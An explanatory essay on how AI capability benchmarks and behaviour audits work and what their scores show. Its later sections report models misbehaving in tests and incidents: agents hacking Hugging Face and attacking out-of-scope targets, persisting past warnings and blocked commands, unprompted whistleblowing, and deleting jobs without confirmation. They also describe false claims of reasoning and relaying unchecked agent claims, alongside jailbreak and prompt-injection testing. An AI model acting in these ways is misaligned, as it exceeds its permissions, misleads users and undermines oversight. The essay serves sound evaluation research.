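MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which Gopher did so well, has errors in around 6.5% of its questions, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores, presumably because they have stopped rising.

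A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. The score at which faulty questions or inconsistent marking outweigh any real difference between models is often called a noise ceiling, and it can be well below 100%. OpenAI has said that scores on HealthBench, its test of conversations about health, are close to this ceiling. Doctors disagree about what a good answer should include, so the last few points on such a test may reflect agreement with particular doctors more than better advice.

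Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found much the same in programming. The study compares 34 models from ten developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026, mostly using scores the developers reported themselves. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, the top five were within 1.3 percentage points of one another. With 500 tasks, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of tasks alone, which is larger than that gap. The same models' scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, spanned 9.1 points, enough to distinguish between them at that time.

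A test can also be too hard to be informative. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that models of different ability will all score zero if a test is too hard for them, and 100% if it is too easy. A benchmark can compare models only during the short period when their scores fall between these extremes.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that humans could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, the foundation verified a score of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The March scores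 were therefore a poor guide to how soon models would manage this kind of reasoning.

The two November scores also show how much results depend on the setup. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Anthropic's model was therefore ahead when both models used that setup, but a table of each company's best scores would put OpenAI's first. ARC-AGI-3 still separates the leading models on the standard setup, but Astra has no room left to improve on the adapted one.

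A saturated test is still good evidence that a model can do the tasks in it. But in safety work, developers often want to show that a model lacks some dangerous ability. A low score on a hard test can support that claim. Once the model does well, the developer needs a harder test or an argument that the score means less than it seems to. Anthropic was in this position with its simulated influence campaign.

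### Whether benchmarks all measure the same thing

Scores on very different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together, which is the best reply to critics of narrow tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the model rankings from about 15 benchmarks, using a measure on which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median for a pair of benchmarks was 0.73. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and programming, agreed nearly as well (0.68) as pairs from the same category (0.79).

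Factor analysis finds the smallest number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations between test scores. Suppose many models take tests in mathematics, programming and law, and a single factor correlates 0.9 with the mathematics scores, 0.8 with the programming scores and 0.7 with the law scores. If nothing else links the tests, mathematics and programming should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, mathematics and law at 0.63, and programming and law at 0.56. In practice, an analyst starts with the correlations between tests and works backwards to the factors. Squaring a test's correlation with the factor gives the share of variation in that test's scores that the factor explains. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, an average of 65%, and the rest comes from skills specific to each test and from chance.

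Real benchmarks give similar numbers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, although two further factors were larger than chance would produce. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4%. The last two figures come from principal component analysis, a related method that tends to give higher numbers because it also includes some of the noise specific to each test. On the three imaginary tests it would give 76% instead of 65%.

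Ho and colleagues turned this regularity into a measuring instrument. They assume that a single number, C, captures each model's capability, and they give every benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, that reflects how quickly it saturates. Leaving aside the marks a model can get by guessing, its expected score is then

σ(s(C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory, applied here to a whole benchmark instead of a single question. Because the sets of models that have taken different benchmarks overlap, a computer can place about 40 benchmarks and 200 models on one scale, including models that never took the same test. Epoch AI publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index gets round saturation, since harder benchmarks take over as older ones fill up. Ho and colleagues admit that summing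 up a model in one number is an over-simplification, but say that the rankings look plausible.

These results are a problem for the claim that every conclusion beyond what a test measured needs its own evidence. If one number predicts most of a model's scores, a developer could drop many of the thirty or so capability benchmarks at the back of a system card and lose little information. But this argument has several limits.

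Part of the correlation comes from mixing older and newer models. Among schoolchildren aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet spell better because they tend to be older, but the pattern would mostly disappear in a class of ten-year-olds. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. The correlation is therefore a weaker guide for someone choosing between two models released this autumn.

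A correlation across many models can also predict a single model's score poorly. Amin found a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and GPQA, a science test, about the same as in the example above for mathematics and programming. From the fitted trend, a model that scores 80% on the programming test should get about 87% on the science test, but the 95% prediction interval is 16 points either way, from 71% to above 100%. A model's settings can also change how far its score is from the trend. When GPT-5.4 used more computation for each answer, its science score rose by 7.8 points relative to what its programming score would predict.

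Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The analysis found one large component, which explained about half the variance, and a much smaller second one of borderline statistical significance. The second component was associated with strength at agentic tasks and weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models were at one end of it and OpenAI's at the other. The article treats this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic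 had concentrated on programming agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

The difference matters for anyone who wants to run fewer tests. In the deep world, a good score on existing benchmarks should carry over to a task nobody has thought of. In the contingent world, it carries over only to tasks somebody has worked on, and the uses that surprise developers are disproportionately ones nobody has worked on. A strong common factor also doesn't show that a benchmark predicts anything outside the set. *One Capability or Many?* found that, for economic benchmarks, tests of how scores correlate with each other and tests of what they predict give conflicting results about validity.

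These findings all concern capability, and there is much less reason to expect a common factor in propensity. Developers try to raise every capability score, but they can train one model to refuse more and another to refuse less. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 has roughly the same knowledge as the ordinary version but behaves very differently when someone asks for something dangerous. Propensities also don't all improve together from one release to the next. Mythos 5.1 was more honest about unfinished work than earlier models, but it accepted claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 did.

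Scores on some safety tests improve with general capability. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, who found strong correlations of this kind and warned of "safetywashing", in which a company presents an ordinary gain in ability as a gain in safety. Such tests may be measuring capability rather than safety. For example, a model can give dangerous medical advice because it lacks medical knowledge, so a more capable model would look safer without being any more careful.

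A developer could therefore use the factor studies to justify running fewer capability benchmarks. To justify running fewer behaviour tests, someone would need to give many models a broad set of those tests and show that the results are correlated even among models of equal capability. Epoch AI's index and the study of 156 models can't show this because they use capability benchmarks.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

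If most benchmarks measure roughly one thing, it is tempting to look for a more direct measure of it. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen before. For a passage of n words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it (in practice, to the i-th token, which may be only part of a word). If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing blindly among eight equally likely words. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that scaling laws predict.

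Pachocki argues that today's varied methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so progress in prediction is what to track. Perplexity also avoids some of the faults reviewers find in benchmarks. Nobody has to choose tasks or write an answer key, and the measure won't saturate until models reach the limit of how predictable text is, which the constant e represents in the usual scaling formula.

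Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the independent evaluator METR, that OpenAI's own published figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out data from OpenAI's codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and since February 2026 it has fallen about seven times as fast.

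Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a specified milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called more broadly for limits on how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

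Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

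凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point using OpenAI's own graph, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little despite coming out almost three years apart. This suggests that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training.

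These examples are strong evidence against relying on perplexity alone, but weaker evidence against using it as one measure among several, as Pachocki proposed. He had himself listed advances outside the first stage of training among its problems. Kaplan also judges one summary number against another, an overall capability score that has the faults of the benchmarks that go into it.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses open-weight models to estimate how much progress a cap on perplexity would prevent. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the best private models behaved the same way, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they would, especially if a cap led companies to put all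 their effort into later training.

Kaplan's second objection is that perplexity is easy to game, because a company could alter its training to worsen the model's perplexity without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model could give zero probability to any word containing the letter Z and still be very capable, but its perplexity would become infinite as soon as such a word appeared, because the formula takes the logarithm of the probability. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens.

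The third objection is that a limit on the first stage would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that Anthropic also worries companies could use the wait to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused improvements an overhang, and warn that a company could catch up very quickly once a limit was relaxed or broken. They still support a limit on perplexity, because it would gain time and developers could amend a shared standard once one existed.

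Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring matters most for reading a system card, since a model that can hide what it is doing can appear to behave better in tests than it really does. But all three measures concern what AI can do, while Pachocki's condition for raising a limit is that developers can understand and monitor how it behaves.

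## How behaviour tests are built and what they report

Developers use behaviour tests to measure habits that capability scores and perplexity do not, such as how often a model ignores a warning or reports work it has not done. They publish the results in the behaviour catalogues in their system cards. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI reports that the model persisted after a warning in 19% of test runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

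To get a figure like this, a tester names a behaviour, prepares situations in which it could occur, runs the model in them many times, grades what the model did and calculates a rate. The tester makes choices at every step, and these choices can change the figure a great deal even when the model stays the same.

### From a behaviour to a percentage

One model could get quite different rates on three similar measures because they define the behaviour differently. For example, a programming agent might tell its user that all the tests passed when it never ran them. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has one entry for false claims that a task is complete or verified, and another for deceiving users, which covers only intentional deception. A careless mistake about the tests would count towards only the first. OpenAI's closest equivalent, "coding deception", covers misleading statements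 in the model's final message, so it would not include a false claim that the model withdrew before the end.

The definition of a behaviour also determines whether a test measures propensity at all. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates the whole process and reports results for 16 models on four behaviours. One is "delusional sycophancy", in which a model encourages a user's fantastical beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. Another is sabotage, but here the tester instructs the model to pursue a hidden harmful goal. A high score therefore shows that the model can and will carry out sabotage when told to, but doesn't show whether it would start on its own. The charts for both behaviours look the same, with a lower bar being better.

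Next the tester needs scenarios, usually difficult ones, because a behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand ordinary conversations would take too long to find. OpenAI built its main set of harmful conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent normal use.

Choosing scenarios this way can distort comparisons too. OpenAI generated its fixed set of jailbreak prompts with attacking models told to defeat earlier GPT models. Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts about high-risk biology, while Astra refused 97.3%. Astra is probably much harder to trick, but the gap is also partly due to the prompts being designed to beat the older models. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra just learned to spot one attacker's style.

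A set of scenarios can also reward a trait it wasn't meant to measure. In one of Anthropic's tests of thoroughness, a model investigates a failing job on a computer cluster, and the evidence points to a machine that is actually healthy. The right decision is always to leave the machine alone, so a model that never touched anything would get full marks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5, but Anthropic attributes this to Opus 4.7 being more hesitant to act. Adding some cases in which the machine really was faulty would fix this.

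When a model writes the test scenarios, their content depends on which model the tester chooses. Gupta and colleagues asked several models to write questions for a test of political bias. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote the most that leaned towards the Democrats. The choice of model to play the user also affects the scores. In another experiment, they compared an ordinary model with one instructed to grow steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The two models' scores differed by about 1 point out of 10 when GPT-5 played the user, and by about 6 points when other models did.

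The tester then runs each scenario repeatedly, because a model picks its words partly at random and may behave differently each time. The rate also depends on conditions such as the instructions the model receives, how long it may reason, whether the company's safeguards are switched on, and how much work comes before the critical moment. OpenAI tested whether dots, its always-on agent that runs on Astra, keeps to the limits of each job when it does several in a row. Graders flagged 8.6% of runs when five other tasks came between the first and last, mostly for moderate overreach such as carrying information from one job into another. They flagged 19.7% when there were ten tasks in between.

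A program can grade some results, such as whether a file still exists. For anything that takes judgement, the tester needs people or a model grader, which is an AI model that reads the transcript and scores it. To check their model graders, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to their scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean it ranked the transcripts in the same order), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was next at 0.75. Both had an advantage because the researchers had refined the grading instructions by correcting these two models' mistakes. Opus 4.1 agreed with people best on transcripts where the behaviour was blatant or absent. GPT-5 was less consistent and often gave the same transcript a different score when asked again.

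People sometimes overrule a model grader. In two of OpenAI's tests of dots, the grader flagged one run in each as an attempt to get round a restriction, and a manual review found that both were false alarms. Checking flagged runs is sensible, but a review limited to them can only lower the reported failure rate. To find failures that the grader missed, someone also has to read some of the transcripts it passed.

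Finally, the tester turns the grades into a rate. Bloom's graders give each transcript a score out of 10 for how strongly it shows the behaviour, and the published rate is the share scoring 7 or more. If ten transcripts scored 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9, the rate would be 20%, but a cut-off of 6 would make it 50%. The rate can also depend on which runs are counted. OpenAI tested whether agents would follow improper instructions that it had left on a simulated message board, and counted only the runs in which the agent found the board. This made little difference for most models, which nearly always found it, but GPT-6 Luna found it in only 76% of runs.

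A rate from a limited number of runs is also uncertain. If a model misbehaves in a share p of n independent runs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. For a rate of 20%, the margin is 8 percentage points with 100 runs and 2.5 with 1,000. For rates close to 0% or 100%, statisticians use other formulas. OpenAI tested whether dots would adjust when its permissions changed partway through a task, and it passed in 45 of 49 cases, or 91.8%. One standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 81% to 97%, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

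Repeating a scenario adds less information than writing a new one. When Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times, some almost always produced the behaviour and some almost never did, so running these again would have added little. If a tester records a rate of 20% from 500 runs, each with a different scenario, the margin of error is about 3.5 points. If the 500 runs are instead 50 scenarios run ten times each, and the outcome depends entirely on the scenario, the margin is about 11 points.

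### How models came to write the tests

In 2022 people still wrote most tests by hand, and the main advance was in breadth. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022), by Srivastava and more than 400 co-authors, introduced BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from researchers on subjects from linguistics and chess to social bias. Larger models did better overall but tended to show more social bias when a question was ambiguous.

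The same year, Stanford's HELM project, which Saxon and colleagues later criticised, tested 30 models on the same 16 core scenarios (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022). Where possible, it measured seven things in each scenario, including fairness, toxicity and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Before HELM, the average model had results for only 18% of those scenarios, so two models often couldn't be compared on the same test. HELM raised that share to 96%.

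Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had language models write the questions, many of them about propensities. The models produced 154 sets of questions and labelled which answers showed the behaviour being tested. Hired reviewers agreed with 90% to 100% of those labels. The researchers found that larger models more often repeated a user's opinion back to them, a form of sycophancy. More training on human feedback made some behaviours worse. For example, models expressed stronger political views and a stronger wish not to be shut down.

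Most of these questions asked a model to choose between fixed answers, so they measured what it said about itself. A model that says it would accept being shut down might act differently if it had a task to finish and access to the shutdown controls. To observe actions, a tester needs a setting with files, tools and other people, which takes a long time to build by hand.

### Automated audits

In an automated audit, a model builds that setting. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, in October 2025. A researcher begins with a "seed instruction", a short description of a situation to explore. A model called the auditor plans the test and writes the background instructions for the target, which is the model being tested. The auditor then writes the user's messages, invents tools such as an email account, and makes up whatever those tools return. If one approach produces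 nothing useful, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. It can also write part of the target's side of the conversation to see whether the target continues in the same way. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy, so that people can read the most worrying transcripts first.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In some scenarios, the target model had a routine job at a fictional organisation, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and there was evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Several models tried to report the wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Some did so even when the supposed offence was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests the models may have been following a familiar kind of story more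 than trying to prevent harm.

Anthropic then changed one feature of these scenarios at a time. In the original version, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest average whistleblowing score, about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 had the lowest, about 0.25. When the instructions no longer gave the model freedom to act on its own, GPT-5's score fell below 0.05. A whistleblowing score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the instructions allowed.

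Petri is mainly useful for exploring. When a tester finds a behaviour with it, they can use Bloom to write many scenarios around that behaviour and estimate how often it occurs. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, relies on it to check whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic (2026) added 70 scenarios in January, and later gave the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company would control it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now comes with more than 170 seed instructions.

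An invented office or codebase can look fake, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code from deployed products. Their "realism win rate", which measures how hard audit transcripts are to tell from real ones, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about earlier audits of cheating, though most of the new transcripts still looked less real than the genuine ones.

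The audit in the Opus 5 card is much larger than the first Petri trial. Anthropic has about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most of them written by people, and runs each twice, for about 3,200 sessions per model. A session can contain dozens of conversations, because the auditor (which Anthropic calls the investigator) can start again any number of times. In many sessions the target uses real tools on an isolated computer instead of made-up ones. Another 163 scenarios begin partway through real sessions that offered a particularly good chance to undermine Anthropic or its safety work. For Opus 5, the investigators were a Mythos model and a version of Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and the judge was Mythos 5, so Anthropic made every model involved.

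The judge scores nearly every transcript on several dozen qualities, whether or not they fit the scenario, so it checks a conversation about personal finance for political propaganda as well as dishonesty. This can catch problems where nobody expected them, but it makes the averages hard to interpret. Suppose only 40 of the 3,200 sessions give the model a chance to help with fraud, and it helps every time, scoring 9 out of 10 in those sessions and 1 in the rest. Its average for fraud would be just 1.1. For this reason, Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

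Comparisons are more reliable than absolute scores, but they also depend on the setup. Gupta and colleagues tested whether four Claude models favour their own work when judging it against alternatives. They varied the setup and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was 0.66 when they changed the number of examples they gave Bloom, 0.63 when they changed the length of the conversation, and only 0.38 when they changed how much the testing model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every setup, as it had been in Anthropic's own card, but the order of the other three shifted considerably. A large lead that holds across setups is therefore much better evidence than a small one.

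### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's comparison shows several very large differences between Astra and Sol. The first three rows of the table give results at each model's highest reasoning setting. OpenAI ran the tests in the first four rows without some or all of the protections that users normally have.

| Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relation to Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|
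| Trying to get round a second model's refusal to allow a command | 5% | 0% | OpenAI built the test afterwards |
| Persisting after a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% | OpenAI built the test afterwards |
| Attacking planted targets outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% | OpenAI made no training tasks to match the test, but penalised cheating in others |
| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work, without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | OpenAI trained Astra to take care with consequential actions |
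| The same, with the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | OpenAI also trained Astra to follow the policy |

In the first test, a second model has just blocked the tested model's command as unsafe. The tested model passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it tries much the same thing again or exploits a weakness in the blocking system. Most of Sol's failures were simple repeats, and it exploited a weakness in only 0.3% of runs.

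The warnings test is similar, but the obstacle is part of the working environment, such as a notice that the model lacks access to a file. A model fails if it finds another way to do the task that goes against the spirit of the restriction. Grading this takes more judgement, because asking a colleague for the file would be fine but finding an unprotected copy might not be. OpenAI says that most of the situations are low-stakes and that its other safeguards would plausibly stop many of the attempts. Sol's 64% failure rate therefore shows a strong tendency to work around restrictions, though most of these runs would have done little damage. Astra still failed in almost one run in five.

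The third test follows an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In these exercises, a model proves it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden piece of text called the flag. For the test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and put a second copy of the flag on surrounding systems that the model had no permission to attack. Reaching this copy took real effort, so a model could hardly do so by accident. Sol mounted a substantial attack on these systems in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

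Sol's figure varies between OpenAI's publications. The Astra launch announcement gives 48% for what appears to be the same test, and an appendix to the card gives 59.6% for a slightly updated version. Astra's figure is 0% each time, so the difference between the models is well established for this kind of problem. But OpenAI points out that the test covers only two planted systems and unusually hard problems, and when the AI Security Institute ran its own simulation, it saw Astra attack out-of-scope targets.

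For the office tests, OpenAI had the models work in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. Sol caused a harmful outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. Unauthorised purchases and payments were the most common problem for both, at 38.0% for Sol and 6.8% for Astra on the tasks that tested for them.

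These figures come from runs without the confirmation policy, a page of instructions on when the model must ask the user before acting. Users get the policy by default, and with it Sol's rate fell by more than half, to 8.0%, and Astra's fell to 3.0%. The figures with the policy are closer to what a customer would see, but those without it are better evidence of what each model tends to do. Astra disclosed private data about as often with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%).

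Sol is also a weak baseline. GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in the same family, had a rate of 13.5% on the office tests without the policy. OpenAI reported in its card for the GPT-5.6 family that these models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended in programming tasks. Some of Astra's improvement may therefore reverse an earlier decline.

The card also gives some results as ratios, which are less stable than differences when one rate is small. In one test, the model gets a question that calls for a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if its answer doesn't mention the broken tool. OpenAI first reported that Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. It later updated the test slightly, and an appendix gives failure rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of nearly 49. Sol usually failed and Astra rarely did in both versions of the test.

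The last column of the table matters because contamination affects behaviour tests as well as benchmarks. A model can learn the right response to particular scenarios without learning the general habit. OpenAI states that it built the first two tests after Astra's training ended, so Astra can't have practised on them. The third is weaker evidence on this point, but OpenAI says it did not train Astra on anything designed to resemble the test or the incident. Good results on these tests suggest that lessons from other tasks carried over. The office results are less informative about this because OpenAI trained Astra directly on the kind of caution they measure.

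A test built after training may still contain situations like those in the training data, and the advantage of building it later doesn't last. If OpenAI uses Astra's failures on the warnings test to decide how to train the next model, the same test will be weaker evidence about that model.

### Findings that developers did not want

The judge in an audit scores a fixed list of qualities, so a behaviour that isn't on the list is usually noticed only when someone reads the transcripts. Anthropic had models summarise about one and a half million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training, and found that Opus 5 often gave a confident answer that its reasoning didn't support. For one visual puzzle, it reasoned that the usual answer to such questions was B, then told the user that it had worked out B from the directions of the diagonals.

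The card also has a test called "overconfidence", which measures whether a model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. Opus 5 nearly always did, and it scored higher than any earlier Claude model. Overconfidence was still one of the main complaints of people who tried the model before release, so the near-maximum score does not show that the problem is solved. Anthropic says it plans to develop new measures.

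Comparing versions under the same conditions produced other unwelcome findings. Opus 5 ignored explicit limits slightly more often than Mythos 5, despite better overall scores. In one session, Opus 5 was reminded that deleting data required the user's confirmation in the current turn, but it treated an earlier request to clean up as enough and deleted 120 jobs. It was also slightly more condescending than the other models in the comparison. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, released in September, was slightly worse on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 had refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model it tested, while helping the most with legitimate security work.

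Such admissions are more credible than good results because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own model's faults. But a company can report only the faults it has looked for. Before releasing the Opus 5 card, Anthropic used Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. The comparison showed that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Internal reports suggested that Opus 5 sometimes passed on those agents' claims to users without checking them, and the audit had hardly covered such settings.

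## What a low failure rate does and does not show

Several of the results OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra are zeros. In its tests, Astra never tried to get round a blocked command and never attacked the planted targets in the hacking exercises. Even a zero, the best possible result, does not show how rare the behaviour is, because a tester can easily miss something that happens once in a thousand runs.

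### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a share p of runs and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean result at the usual 95% level, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

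Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications from keyhole operations. The paper gave the rule for series of more than 30 patients, because the approximation is poor for very small samples.

If a test finds no failures in 500 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/500, or 0.6%. A model with that failure rate would fail about 6,000 times in a million similar uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 500 clean runs can't establish that. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million clean runs. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 5, with about 3,200 sessions, could not rule out a behaviour that occurs in one session in 1,100.

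The bound is not an estimate of how often the model fails. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that using such bounds in later calculations to be conservative can backfire. They recommend combining the test with whatever else is known by starting from a prior, a judgement made before the test about which failure rates are plausible. Someone who treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test should expect a rate of about 0.2% after 500 clean runs. Another common "neutral" prior gives 0.1%. If a long record with very similar models already pointed to one failure in 10,000 runs, another 500 clean runs would hardly change the estimate. Developers of AI models seldom have such a record, because behaviour can change so much between releases. For example, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the planted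 targets in more than half of its runs.

The n in the formula is often smaller than the total number of runs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that in drug safety the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age group. If only 50 of a model's 500 clean runs involved medical advice, the bound for medical advice is 6%, ten times the overall bound. The overall bound is itself about 6% if the 500 runs are 50 scenarios repeated ten times each and the outcome depends entirely on the scenario.

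The formula also assumes that the tester notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, tells them to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If a model grader catches only half of all failures, 500 runs with no detected failures are equivalent to 250 runs with a perfect grader, which doubles the bound to 1.2%.

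An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed if the attacker keeps trying. If an attack works 0.6% of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success is about 9% in 15 tries and about 95% in 500. For Astra, OpenAI cites a test by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, using 1,810 prompt injection attacks. The estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, since some attacks work nearly every time and others never do, so testers have to measure the effect of repeated attempts directly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance and report it with the result.

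### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A count of failures doesn't measure how close the model came to failing. A model may refuse two prompts in a test, even though it would answer one of them once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses differences like this to estimate risks that a test is too small to reveal.

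They measure each prompt's "elicitation probability", p, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Then they convert p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The forecasting method plots the ten highest prompt scores, each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line. Extending that line forecasts the highest score in a much larger set of prompts.

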